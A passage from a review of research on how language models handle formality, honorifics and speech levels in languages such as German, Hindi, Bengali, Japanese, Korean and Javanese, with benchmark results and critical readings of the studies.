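| Language | Call centre | Telephone conversation | Chat about a topic |
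|---|---|---|---|
| French | 95% | 60% | 66% |
| Hindi | 95% | 52% | 68% |
| German | 78% | 10% | 11% |
| Japanese | 70% | 27% | 37% |
| Spanish | 56% | 6% | 3% |
| Italian | 29% | 4% | 1% |
| Dutch | 29% | 4% | 0% |

Merx and colleagues argue that models fall back on the written register of their training text, which makes their translations of conversation too stiff. Across these seven languages, a more formal default was associated with less suitable translations of social media posts (rank correlation −0.96) and speech (−0.82), but not of news (−0.07). However, seven languages is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't show where the default came from. German also doesn't fit a general lean towards formality, since about nine in ten of the chat translations used the familiar form. Bangla may be different, as Sijan and colleagues found that models tend to be too polite in that language.

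If assistants behave like this translator, they may address a German user as *Sie* when the user asks about a late parcel and as *du* when the conversation moves to football.

### Respect for other people in Hindi and Bengali

The largest comparison of existing text with model output concerns referent honorifics. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* with respect and *vah chikitsak hai* without. Bengali (Bangla) makes the same distinction with *tini* and *se*. A Wikipedia biography in either language has to use one or the other, and Wikipedia's editing guidelines don't say which. For *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) collected just over 10,000 articles per language, nearly all about people, with a few about gods, animals and fictional characters. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label whether the first paragraph of each article used honorific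 forms, along with eight facts about the subject, such as age group, gender and reputation.

Honorifics appeared in 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones. Native speakers checked 100 articles per language and agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 93% in Hindi and 85% in Bengali. The true Bengali figure is probably higher than 86.6%, because most of GPT-4o's errors in Bengali were missed honorifics.

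Mukherjee and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of an honorific when the others stay the same. The odds are the number of articles with honorifics divided by the number without. The ratios below follow from their estimates.

| Comparison | Hindi: odds of an honorific | Bengali: odds of an honorific |
|---|---|---|
| Famous rather than infamous | 5.0 times as high | 4.7 times as high |
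| Male rather than female | 2.2 times as high | 1.2 times as high |
| From the language's own culture rather than foreign | 1.6 times as high | 1.3 times as high |

Hindi articles used honorifics for about 82% of men and 68% of women, and Bengali articles for 88% and 85%. Malala Yousafzai gets honorifics in Bengali but not in Hindi. Lord Lytton, who was British, and R. E. Dyer, the British officer responsible for the 1919 Jallianwala Bagh massacre, get none in either language. Honorific use also varies with age, especially in Bengali, where about 94% of articles on people over 60 use honorifics, compared with 87% in Hindi.

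The results for infamy come from only 83 Hindi and 130 Bengali articles. The gender gap in Hindi is much better supported, but its cause is less certain because the analysis left out profession. If Hindi editors write less respectfully about film actors than about politicians, and more of the women are actors, profession would explain some of the gap. Whatever the cause, the articles would still give a model fewer examples of respectful verbs for women.

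To see whether models do the same, Mukherjee and colleagues gave six of them four tasks in each language:

- write a paragraph in Hindi or Bengali about a named subject;
- write one about an invented character;
- write about the named subject in English, then translate the paragraph;
- do the same for an invented character.

Each prompt listed characteristics taken from the Wikipedia data, for example that the subject was an infamous man from another culture. The researchers ran every prompt five times and used GPT-4o to label the results. They put the total at 40,000 annotated outputs, but their breakdown (four tasks and two languages, with 10,000 examples for each task in each language) comes to 80,000. They also mention only 1,000 subjects in their abstract.

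These are the shares of paragraphs with honorifics when the prompt named the subject:

| Model | Hindi, written directly | Hindi, translated from English | Bengali, written directly | Bengali, translated from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 56% | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 38% | 99.6% | 50% |
| Gemma 7B | 73% | 50% | 27% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 29% | 76% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 64% | 99% | 63% |
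| Krutrim 2 | 71% | 35% | 97% | 53% |

In each language, five of the six models used fewer honorifics when they translated from English. English "he" and "she" don't mark respect, so some honorifics are probably lost in translation. Oddly, in eleven of the twelve cases, translations about invented characters had more honorifics than those about named subjects.

The models' use of honorifics most resembled Wikipedia's in how they treated infamous people. When writing directly about named subjects in Hindi, all six models were less likely to use honorifics for infamous people than for famous ones, though the difference was tiny for Qwen. Five of the six did the same in Bengali. GPT-4o, Llama and Krutrim were more likely to use honorifics for women in both languages, while Gemma, Mistral and Qwen were more likely to use them for men.

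Most models, five in Hindi and four in Bengali, also used honorifics more often for people from the language's own culture. In Hindi, GPT-4o used them more often for foreigners when the prompt gave a name, but more often for locals when it had to invent the character. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will treat a group the same way across different kinds of prompt.

Contrary to their expectations, Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the models don't use honorifics the way Wikipedia does. Wikipedia is a large part of many models' training text, but other training text may explain the difference. In a pilot study, the researchers found that newspapers used honorifics for almost everyone. On social media, cricket fans who normally refer to a player respectfully may stop after the team loses. A model learns from all of these sources, so its use of honorifics needn't match any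 one of them.

### Training on preferred answers

After the first stage, companies usually train a model on comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. This training makes answers like the preferred one more likely, and it could easily change the model's form of address without anyone intending it. If the people comparing German answers are at work and find *Sie* more professional, the model may learn to say *Sie* to everyone.

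That part is conjecture, because Ersoy and colleagues tested models without this kind of training and left its effect on formality to later research. Companies can use it to teach formality deliberately. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe building a translation model at the AI company Cohere. For one set of comparisons, they added requirements, such as a level of formality, to translation requests and had a model judge how well several translations met them. They used the best translation as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one. Similar training can teach more elaborate customs, as Gohari Sadr and colleagues showed with Persian *taarof*.

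### Supplying what English leaves out

The English "you" doesn't show how formal a translation should be, and researchers found several ways to supply that information before AI assistants became common. Sennrich and colleagues added a formality marker to the English sentence, as SYSTRAN's engineers did for Korean. To choose the marker for each training sentence, Sennrich's team wrote rules that labelled the German translation as familiar, formal or neutral, based on its pronouns and commands. For example, *Ruf mich zurück* ("Call me back") is familiar and *Rufen Sie mich zurück* is formal.

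Half the training sentences were left unmarked so that the translation system would still work when nobody specified a level of formality. Random markers were also added to neutral sentences, which taught the system to ignore the marker when there was no one to address. On the 2,000 test sentences, the formal marker produced 1,728 formal translations and 64 familiar ones, while the familiar marker produced 1,831 familiar and 28 formal ones.

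The system occasionally overrode the marker. It translated "You foolish boy" as *Du dummer Junge* even with a formal marker, which is reasonable because people rarely use *Sie* when saying this. When the researchers set each marker to match the human translation, the system's BLEU score, which measures similarity to that translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 20.7 to 23.9. However, the user still had to know which form was right.

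A second method was to train on pairs of translations that differ in formality. Nădejde, Currey and colleagues (2022), in *CoCoA-MT*, give the example "Are you sure?", which can be translated into German as the formal *Sind Sie sich sicher?* or the informal *Bist du dir sicher?* A model can learn from such pairs what to change and what to leave alone. *FAME-MT Dataset* (2024) describes CoCoA-MT as having about 1,000 examples in each of eight languages, with the phrases that make a sentence formal or informal marked. Nădejde and colleagues report that models trained on such pairs produced the requested formality 82% of the time on kinds of text seen in training and 73% of the time on others.

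In *Using natural language prompts for machine translation*, Garcia and Firat (2022) used a method that needed no training. They put "Your majesty:" in front of 100 English sentences, ran them through Google Translate and deleted the translated greeting. They scored the translations by subtracting the number of informal pronouns from the number of formal ones.

| Target language | Without "Your majesty:" | With "Your majesty:" |
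|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −34 | 89 |
| French | −6 | 11 |
| Turkish | 23 | 59 |
| German | 40 | 74 |
| Telugu | 93 | 99 |

The Spanish result is striking, but the French results hardly changed. The method also worked in only one direction, and a user would have had to know about it to use it.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Newer systems accept a plain request such as "use the formal form". Cohere's engineers added training for this after human testers found that early versions of their model handled formality poorly. Kocmi and colleagues collected social text in eight languages, including Japanese, Korean and Polish, and had a language model label each sample formal, informal or ambivalent. They then translated the samples into English and turned each label into a written instruction. The method resembles the one from 2016, but uses a sentence instead of a marker. One advantage is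 that the model learns from Japanese, Korean or Polish text that people actually wrote.

Merx and colleagues used the CoCoA-MT sentences to test how well such requests work. When they told Gemma 3 27B to use a formal or informal register, it did so in 95.0% of the translations they could score. When they only described the situation, it used the intended form in 93.1%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They could score only translations that contained one of the marked phrases. The share that did ranged from 39% for Japanese to 81% for Dutch.

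The 93.1% comes from their second attempt. In the first, one of the descriptions meant to prompt formal address was "a public discussion forum between two people who have just met". With that description, the model used formal address in 89.8% of Hindi translations and 72.3% of Japanese ones, but in only 7.4% of German ones, compared with 100% in German when the researchers asked for it outright. They concluded that the model was following local custom, since Germans who meet in online forums normally say *du*. They replaced the forum with a professional conference, and the results improved.

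If a developer tells an assistant "you are talking to strangers on our forum", it uses a form of address suited to each language. Telling it to "be formal" instead produces *Sie* in German, even though Germans say *du* on such a forum. A developer who has already decided on *Sie* should name it in the instructions.

More detailed instructions don't always help. When Merx and colleagues described the audience and subject as well as naming the register, accuracy averaged about 88%, lower than with the bare instruction, and fell to 71% in Hindi. In their separate test on Javanese, adding instructions to the very small 4B version of Gemma raised its rate of serious failures from 7.0% to 45.5%, mostly because it answered in another language, such as Indonesian, or didn't translate at all. Extra training on examples from the larger model reduced the rate to 4.0%.

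A model can write its own instruction if nobody supplies one. Merx and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B read the surrounding paragraph, describe the audience and tone, and then translate using that description. In five languages, this improved tone on average 71% as much as a human-checked instruction did. An automatic judge scored the tone, and its agreement with native speakers was good in French but only moderate in Khmer and Ukrainian.

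Training for one purpose can also undo training for another. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) reports that methods for protecting a model's general skills during translation training don't protect its ability to follow instructions about the translation. The tests covered formality, grammatical gender and length. A company that adapts a model to its own texts should therefore recheck the model's form of address.

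### Whether a set form lasts

A developer's instruction comes at the start of a conversation, and in a long conversation thousands of words follow it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment in which models departed noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. The proposed explanation is that the instruction influences the model less as other text accumulates.

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested this over much longer conversations. They gave three models standing instructions to be either sarcastic or cold, and kept an uninstructed version of each for comparison. Every version replied to the same 100 scripts of 100 user messages, which produced 90,000 replies in total. An automatic judge rated the replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as empathy and inappropriateness. The table shows how far each instructed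 model was from its own default, early and late in the conversation.

| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

Two of the models lost more than half their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. All three became warmer when they should have stayed cold. The drift was stronger in conversations about medicine, mental health and money than in those about entertainment. Reani and colleagues interpret the drift as a pull towards the manner the companies trained into their models. Their experiment can't distinguish this from the instruction losing its effect, because both would return the model to its default. All three models are also well behind those now in use.

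Drift may not continue forever. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off in rewriting tasks and in models that played customers, and that interventions could change that level.

These experiments tested tone or general adherence to instructions, not how long a model keeps using *Sie* when told to. *Sie* might well last longer than sarcasm. A model has to invent each sarcastic remark, but every earlier *Sie* in the conversation is a cue for the next one, just as the first *votre* in a French translation made the second easier to predict. If the user's messages are full of *du*, though, they could push the model towards *du*. A lapse would also be easier to notice than a small change in tone, because a single *dein* after forty messages with *Ihr* looks like a mistake, while a slightly too warm reply may not.

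A developer can check for that mistake automatically. Rules like those of Sennrich and colleagues detect most German forms of address. Rules also help in Korean, where *LoCar* (2026) reports that models acting as judges often confused *haeyo* and *hapsyo* endings.

### The user's own wording

A user who types *Kannst du mir helfen?* ("Can you help me?") is addressing the assistant with the informal *du*. A question like *Wie lange kocht man Eier?* ("How long does one boil eggs?") doesn't address the assistant at all, though its style may still influence the reply.

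Ersoy and colleagues tested whether models keep the style of a text they are continuing, using openings of about 15 words from formal and informal sources. In Spanish, the models continued formal openings formally at least 78% of the time and informal ones informally at least 76% of the time. In English, they kept an informal style 85% to 94% of the time but a formal one only about a third of the time. These models had no training as assistants, so they were continuing the user's text rather than replying to it. An assistant has more reason to depart from the user's style, for instance when a customer swears at it.

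The politeness of a request might also affect how good the answer is, but the evidence is too weak to give users a good reason to change how politely they write. A 2024 cross-lingual study by Yin and colleagues found that rude prompts made models perform worse. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on PLUM, a set of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, ranging from apologetic to insulting. Based on 22,500 answers, it reports that politeness improves quality by up to 11%. That figure seems to come from the tone of the earlier conversation, since Llama 3 scored 0.639 in English after polite exchanges and 0.578 after rude ones. For the tone of the prompt itself, bald commands such as "Explain quantum entanglement" had the highest average score in English (0.628, against 0.595 for friendly requests). Apologetic requests did best in Hindi and rude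 challenges in Spanish. The score combines eight automatic measures, including readability and grammar, but doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. Some of the measures were designed for English, so the differences between languages may partly come from the scoring.

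## Tests of honorific grammar in Japanese, Korean and Javanese

Telling a model to be respectful only helps if it can produce the respectful words. Suppose a user wants a Japanese sentence telling a colleague that Professor Tanaka is coming tomorrow. The model has to identify Tanaka as the person who deserves respect and form the honorific *irasshaimasu* instead of the merely polite *kimasu*. To check a draft, it also has to identify what kind of respect each verb expresses.

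A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might conjugate every verb correctly but use honorifics for the wrong person, or correctly identify that Tanaka outranks the speaker but fail to produce the respectful verb. Most tests combine at least two of the abilities in one score, which makes a low score hard to interpret. Most also evaluated models that are now out of date.

### Forming the honorific

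In 2023, Sekizawa and Yanaka tested the formation of honorifics almost in isolation by telling the model who deserved respect. Each problem gave a statement such as "The speaker uses honorifics for Tanaka", then a sentence to convert. For example, *Tanaka-san ga itta* ("Tanaka said") should become *Tanaka-san ga osshatta*, which uses the respectful verb for "say". When the people were on casual terms, the model was supposed to leave the sentence unchanged. The researchers built the problems from 39 templates, 23 everyday verbs and the 19 most common Japanese surnames, and marked the answers by hand.

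The test covered two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. One was given only an instruction to convert the sentence, and the other was first trained on 273 solved problems, all with simple sentences.

| Type of sentence | Trained on examples | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|
| One simple clause | 99% | 21% |
| Unusual word order | 45% | 17% |
| One clause inside another | 33% | 12% |
| Direct speech | 29% | 10% |
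| Indirect speech | 23% | 17% |

The version with only an instruction nearly always made the same mistake. It changed the verb ending, for instance from *suru* ("do") to *shimasu*, which is polite to the listener but shows no respect for the person doing the action. This was partly due to the prompt's wording, "proper honorific sentence", which many people would take to include *-masu* forms.

The trained version could produce the respectful forms but overused them in quotations. For example, it kept the respectful *o-kaeri ni naru* in Takahashi's announcement that Kimura is going home, where a direct quotation needs plain *kaeru*. More training on simple sentences seems to have made this worse. With 273 training problems instead of 117, the score on direct speech fell from 37% to 29%, while all the other scores rose.

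Sekizawa and Yanaka concluded that the trained model could generally handle complex sentences, apart from direct speech. Their scores don't support this, since the model got fewer than half the problems right in every complex category and did worst on indirect speech. GPT-3 is so old that the percentages are only of historical interest, but the sentence types are still worth testing on a new model.

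In Javanese, a model needs different words for each speech level. Farhansyah and colleagues tested models on this with Unggah-Ungguh, a set of 4,024 sentences from a dictionary and textbooks of Javanese speech etiquette. Many of the sentences appear at several levels, so the researchers could have a model rewrite a sentence at another level and compare the result with the version in the set. The table shows how GPT-4o raised "Your hair smells nice, what shampoo do you use?" from ngoko to krama alus.

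| Version | hair | your | its smell | use | what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngoko original | rambut | -mu | ambune | nganggo | apa |
| GPT-4o | rambut | panjenengan | ambune | nganggo | punapa |
| Krama alus reference | rikma | panjenengan | gandanipun | ngagem | menapa |

GPT-4o changed "your" and "what" to more polite forms but left the other three words in ngoko, so the listener would hear a respectful pronoun next to the everyday word for their own hair.

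Farhansyah and colleagues scored the rewrites with BLEU, which measures similarity to a reference text on a scale of 0 to 100. BLEU is too strict here because it counts *punapa* and *menapa*, variants of the same word, as different. Comparing the scores with those of a program that copies the input is more informative.

| Rewriting task | Copying the input | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Krama to ngoko | 10.0 | 36.8 |
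| Ngoko to krama | 10.1 | 22.9 |
| Ngoko to krama alus | 8.2 | 19.7 |
| Ngoko to ngoko alus | 30.3 | 23.7 |
| Krama alus to krama | 31.4 | 25.6 |

GPT-4o scored higher than copying the input unchanged in nine of the twelve directions. It scored lower in three where the two versions already share many words, so a good writer would change only a few. Five smaller models, two of them adapted for Indonesia's languages, never scored above 1.3 in any direction, and some of the five frequently answered in Indonesian. GPT-4o had similar trouble translating from Indonesian, scoring 28 into ngoko but only 14 to 16 into each of the other levels.

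All these models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. *Unggah-Ungguh* consists of textbook sentences, whereas people chatting in Javanese often mix in Indonesian, so a model that scores well on it may still converse poorly.

### Keeping to one Korean speech level

A Korean assistant has to keep its endings at the same level of politeness from sentence to sentence. Researchers at the Korean university KAIST and the carmaker BMW tested this for *LoCar*, using questions a driver might ask about the route or the car. They told each of 11 models to answer in *hae* (casual), *haeyo* (polite) or *hapsyo* (formal polite). An answer passed only if every sentence was at the requested level.

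| Model | hae | haeyo | hapsyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 81% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 83% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97% | 43% | 64% |
| HCX-007 | 75% | 22% | 24% |
| Kanana 1.5 | 77% | 7% | 29% |
| Average of all 11 | 85% | 47% | 65% |

The averages are calculated from the 11 models' individual scores, because the published average row doesn't match them. The models did best at the casual level, which a car company is least likely to want, and worst at *haeyo*, the usual style of polite conversation. The five Korean-developed models, which include the last two named in the table, averaged 27% on *haeyo*, against 64% for the other six. Training a model for Korean users evidently doesn't ensure that it can keep to a speech level, though some of the Korean models are fairly small, which may explain part of the gap.

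The typical error was mixing *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. For example, an assistant told to use *hapsyo* might answer *Mokjeokji-kkaji samsip bun geollimnida. Anjeonhage unjeonhaseyo.* ("It's thirty minutes to your destination. Please drive safely.") This answer fails because the second sentence is in *haeyo*.

Few drivers would object to it, though. Korean shop staff and presenters constantly mix *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, which are both polite. The scores measure whether a model obeys a strict instruction, which may matter a great deal to a manufacturer with a house style, but they are a poor guide to how often a model is rude. For most customers, a slip from *haeyo* into *hae* would be far worse than a slip into *hapsyo*, but each counts as one failure.

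GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, so *LoCar* covers much more recent models than the Javanese study, though not the latest. Other recent Korean tests provide less information about honorifics. *KITE* (2025) includes 25 instructions for switching between honorific and informal speech, in a set of 100 that also covers topics such as the two Korean number systems. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) uses K-Pragmatics, a test from the telecoms company KT. It covers honorifics along with proverbs and native and Chinese-derived vocabulary, so a good overall score doesn't necessarily show that a model handles honorifics well. K-Pragmatics and *LoCar*'s data are both proprietary, which makes the results hard to check.

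### Recognising the level

Farhansyah and colleagues also had models label each of the 4,024 Javanese sentences with one of the four levels. For four of the models, the table gives the share of sentences at each level that the model labelled correctly.

| Model | Ngoko | Ngoko alus | Krama | Krama alus | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.1% | 0% | 26.0% | 82.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0% | 43.1% | 10.5% | 83.4% | 50.7% |
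| SahabatAI (Llama 3 8B) | 71.5% | 3.4% | 64.2% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 0% | 34.4% | 0% | 43.0% |

A program that labelled every sentence ngoko would have scored 35%, so even GPT-4o's result is modest. Farhansyah and colleagues describe a general bias towards ngoko and suggest that ngoko dominates the Javanese text these models learned from. That fits Llama's results well, but not GPT-4o's mistakes on the higher levels. GPT-4o's published scores imply that it labelled about 1,650 sentences krama alus, when only 601 were.

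GPT-4o also labelled 44% of the ngoko alus sentences as krama alus. These levels are far apart when all the levels are ranked from lowest to highest, but both use honorific words such as *dhahar* ("eat") for the person being described. GPT-4o may have assigned the highest level based on the honorific word alone, regardless of whether the rest of the sentence was formal.

Much simpler programs did better. One looked up each word's level in a dictionary, then applied fixed rules, and labelled 88% of sentences correctly. A small Javanese language model reached 96% after training on four-fifths of the data. That score may partly reflect having seen the same sentences at another level during training, but the model still scored 93% when all versions of a sentence were kept together in either the training set or the test set. In 2024, a company checking the level of its Javanese texts would therefore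 have done better with a dictionary and fixed rules than with GPT-4o.

A newer collection, *LoraxBench* (2025), covers 20 Indonesian languages and has separate ngoko and krama texts for Javanese, as well as formal and casual texts for Sundanese and Madurese. Testing newer models on it could show whether they still do better in ngoko than in krama, but not whether they have learned to distinguish respect for the person described from respect for the listener, because it leaves out the two *alus* levels.

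### When a model marks the answers

A model's ability to recognise honorific levels matters even when researchers only want to test whether models can produce them, because they often use one model to mark another's answers. If the marking model can't tell two levels apart, the scores are unreliable however good the test questions are.

*LoCar* checked how well models judge speech level before scoring anything. Three people independently labelled whether each of 251 answers kept to the requested speech level, and the majority label counted as correct. Eight models then judged the same answers. On average, they matched the human label 69% of the time, a modest rate for a yes-or-no question.

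| Requested level | Model judge alone | Model judge with a rule |
|---|---|---|
| hae | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| haeyo | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| hapsyo | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| All | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The judges were weakest on *hapsyo*, which they often confused with *haeyo*. Three of the eight agreed with people on 39% of the 54 *hapsyo* answers. They would have done as well by approving every answer, since people had accepted 21 of them. GPT-5 mini, a much newer model than some of the others, agreed with people on only 48%.

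The remedy was a rule that checks the end of each sentence. A model first splits the answer into sentences, and the rule compares each ending with a short list. *Hapsyo* sentences typically end in *-da*, *-kka* or *-o*, and *haeyo* sentences in *-yo*. If any sentence has an ending that belongs only to levels other than the requested one, the answer fails at once. Otherwise it goes to the model judges.

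If the requested level is *hapsyo*, the first of the two sentences about the thirty-minute drive passes because *geollimnida* ends in *-da*, which is on the *hapsyo* list. The second fails because *unjeonhaseyo* ends in *-yo*, which isn't on the list, so the whole answer fails. The rule can be applied without understanding Korean, and it raised average agreement with people from 0.69 to 0.94.

The rule misses other errors. *Samsip bun geollinda* also says that the drive takes thirty minutes, but in the plain style of a newspaper. Because it also ends in *-da*, it passes the *hapsyo* check, and the model judges have to catch it. When the requested level is *haeyo*, the rule can't distinguish *unjeonhaseyo* from the curter *unjeonhaeyo*, which lacks the marker of respect for the driver. It would also accept *Yeollyo-ga bujokhasimnida* ("The fuel is low"), where the verb ending is correct *hapsyo*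 but *-si-* shows respect for the fuel. *LoCar* describes the rule as an error filter, not a complete classifier, which seems right.

The figure of 0.94 may also be slightly too high, because the researchers noticed the confusion while comparing judges with the same human labels used to calculate the agreement scores. The human labellers agreed with each other less about *hapsyo* (0.65) than about *hae* (0.95), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the final scores, *LoCar* took a majority vote of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.1. Gemini and DeepSeek were also among the 11 models tested, so they helped score their own answers. This matters less for speech levels than it might elsewhere, since the rule had already removed the clearest failures.

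A similar rule could check Japanese *-masu* endings, but it wouldn't work for Javanese, where the level depends on words throughout the sentence.

### What a Korean ending means

Korean endings express more than politeness. In *Making Sense of Korean Sentences*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models understand these other meanings. Their dataset, KoSEnd, has 3,000 sentences from learners' essays, newspapers and summaries of academic papers, each with 15 kinds of ending. For example, *-ma* turns "do one's best" into a promise, *choeseoneul dahama* ("I'll do my best"), while *-guna* shows that the speaker has just realised something. Models had to choose the most natural use of an ending from four options.

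The 11 main models scored between 11% and 15%, or between 16% and 21% when they could also answer that no use was natural. Random guessing among four options would normally give 25%, so something besides poor Korean must have lowered the scores. The order of the options was one problem. The researchers asked every question three times with the options rearranged, and the accuracy of EXAONE 3, a Korean-trained model, ranged from about 25% in one order to 5% in another.

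The answer key is uncertain too. Native speakers labelled only 20 sentences from each source, and they often disagreed about the academic ones. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the rest. It matched the speakers' majority view on 47% to 98% of the sentences they had labelled, depending on the kind of ending, the source and whether the comparison included cases with no natural answer. In a smaller trial, two models with 70 billion parameters or more averaged between 35% and 51%. Those models also date from 2024.

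None of the 15 sentence endings in KoSEnd is a *haeyo* or *hapsyo* form, so its scores don't measure whether a model can be polite in Korean. They are sometimes relevant to tone, since an assistant that picks the wrong ending can sound surprised or bossy.

### Knowing who deserves respect

Farhansyah and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios with two speakers to test whether models can work out the right level for themselves. In one, a grandchild hands a grandmother her glasses. The grandchild should speak krama alus, and the grandmother can answer in ngoko. Each model wrote one line for each speaker, and the Javanese classifier described above labelled each line's level.

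The models used the expected level in 41% to 49% of the first speakers' lines and 55% to 60% of the second speakers'. A program that wrote only ngoko would have scored about as well, with 43% and 61%, because ngoko was right for 69 of the first speakers and 97 of the second. GPT-4o scored 43% and 60%. Adding guidelines on when to use each level made no consistent difference.

In one test item, someone asks a friend what the friend's father ate today. The expected speech level is ngoko alus, which is casual towards the friend but respectful towards the father. A version of SahabatAI wrote *Apa sing dimakan bapakmu dina iki?*, using the Indonesian word *dimakan* ("eaten") where a respectful Javanese word belonged. The model may not have recognised that the father deserved respect, or it may not have known the word, and the score is the same either way.

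Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tried to separate such judgements from general fluency in Japanese. The test, J-PragEval, has 56 items for each of four skills:

- choosing the right register, for example when a junior employee speaks to a client's senior manager;
- working out who a sentence is about when it has no subject;
- choosing between verbs such as *ageru* and *kureru*, which both mean "give", but *kureru* is for giving to the speaker or the speaker's group;
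- refusing indirectly, for example with *chotto…* ("it's a little…") instead of a flat no.

Each item has two versions of a situation and two possible continuations. Braun measured which continuation the model assigned a higher probability in each version, and whether this changed with the situation. Braun tested only TinySwallow-1.5B, a very small Japanese model from January 2025.

| Skill | Correct in first version | Correct in second version | Preference changed |
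|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 55% | 34% | 93% |
| Missing subject | 61% | 46% | 77% |
| In-group verbs | 82% | 77% | 79% |
| Indirect refusal | 0% | 2% | 43% |

Braun treats the 93% as strong evidence that the model adapts its honorifics to the situation, but the figures in that row can't all be right. They correspond to 31 correct choices in the first version, 19 in the second and 52 changes of preference. If the situations call for different continuations, the preference changes only when the model is right both times or wrong both times, which can happen on at most 19 + 25 = 44 items. If the same continuation is correct in both, there can be at most 31 + 19 = 50 changes.

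The likely cause is an adjustment for length. Longer continuations are less probable because they contain more words, so Braun divided by length. The table is supposed to include this adjustment, but elsewhere the paper gives the 0% for refusals as the result without it. The percentages of correct answers may therefore be unadjusted while the changes of preference are adjusted. Until someone recalculates the percentages, they are weak evidence in either direction.

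Braun also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell the two versions of each situation apart before the model wrote anything. It was right 96% of the time for register, compared with 64% for a random baseline, so the activations do seem to reflect the difference. But the classifier did almost as well on refusals (95%), where Braun found the items faulty because the two situations differed in more than politeness. Braun wrote all the items and plans to add independent labels from native speakers in a later version. J-PragEval is best seen as a pilot, though its items on missing subjects and in-group verbs cover skills that other tests leave out.

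Emails come closer to what people ask assistants to write. In *JaSocial*, Liu, 石垣 and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 Japanese emails, 200 for each of six relationships: teacher to student, employee to subordinate, student to professor, employee to boss, student to friend, and employee to colleague. They labelled every sentence by its purpose, such as thanking or requesting, and by the kind of honorific it uses. In one example, a student who has forgotten the homework writes to a friend under the subject line "Homework, help!!!" and begins *Gomen!* ("Sorry!"). They labelled all four sentences of the message informal.

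To judge a new email, the 2025 design uses classifiers to estimate the relationship the email seems to express and the shares of its sentences with each purpose and each kind of honorific. It then compares these shares with those typical of that relationship and combines the differences into a score between 0 and 1. For example, an email from a student asking a teacher something should consist largely of requests and thanks, mostly with humble forms.

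*Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation* (Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2026) concluded that current models have limited command of cultural nuance. Its test has the advantage of judging whole emails instead of single verbs, and anyone can rerun it on a newer model because the labelled emails and scoring code are public.

The test's weakness, at least in the 2025 design, is that the shares measure how many honorifics an email contains but not whom they honour. A student who writes *Sensei ga mairimashita* ("The professor came") makes a serious mistake by using a humble verb for the professor's action, but the test counts the verb as one of the many humble forms the email should contain.

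## Tests of choosing the right form from the social situation

A model that can produce every honorific must still judge who should get one. The Javanese and Japanese tests partly tested this, but their scores mixed social judgement with grammar. Two other tests require little grammar. In one, the model only picks one of three Bangla pronouns. In the other, it takes part in Persian courtesies, mostly in English, so a reply fails because the model accepts or refuses at the wrong moment.

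### Three pronouns in 590 situations

Sijan and colleagues built the Bangla test with six native speakers, four Muslim and two Hindu, who had lived in Bangladesh all their lives. Of its 1,719 items, 590 are about pronouns and 392 about names, kinship terms and titles. Another 345 are family-tree puzzles, and the last 392 cover social customs, such as how to get out of a relative's invitation.

In one pronoun item, a mother angrily asks her teenage son how his studies are going. The model has to say whether a mother in a Bangladeshi city would conventionally call him *apni*, *tumi* or *tui*. The respectful *apni* makes no sense here, but the scene doesn't firmly rule out either of the others. *Tumi* is a normal choice from parent to child. Parents also say *tui* to children, and the mother's anger makes *tui* more likely.

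Two annotators labelled each item and could name a second acceptable pronoun. An answer counted as correct if it matched either one. Since 433 items had one right answer and 157 had two, somebody guessing at random would score

(433/590) × 1/3 + (157/590) × 2/3 = 42.2%.

That baseline applies only to pronouns. The items on names, kinship terms and titles have four options and one right answer, so guessing would score 25% on them and about 35% on all 982 address items. The paper's main results table combines the two kinds of item, and a separate chart shows accuracy on pronouns alone. The pronoun percentages below are calculated from the number of pronouns each model got wrong, as implied by the paper's significance tests. The next column is calculated from those percentages.

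| Model | Pronouns | Names, kinship terms, titles | All address items | Family puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 75% | 81% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 71% | 79% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82% | 68% | 76% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 73% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86% | 55% | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73% | 55% | 66% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 69% | 59% | 65% | 64% |
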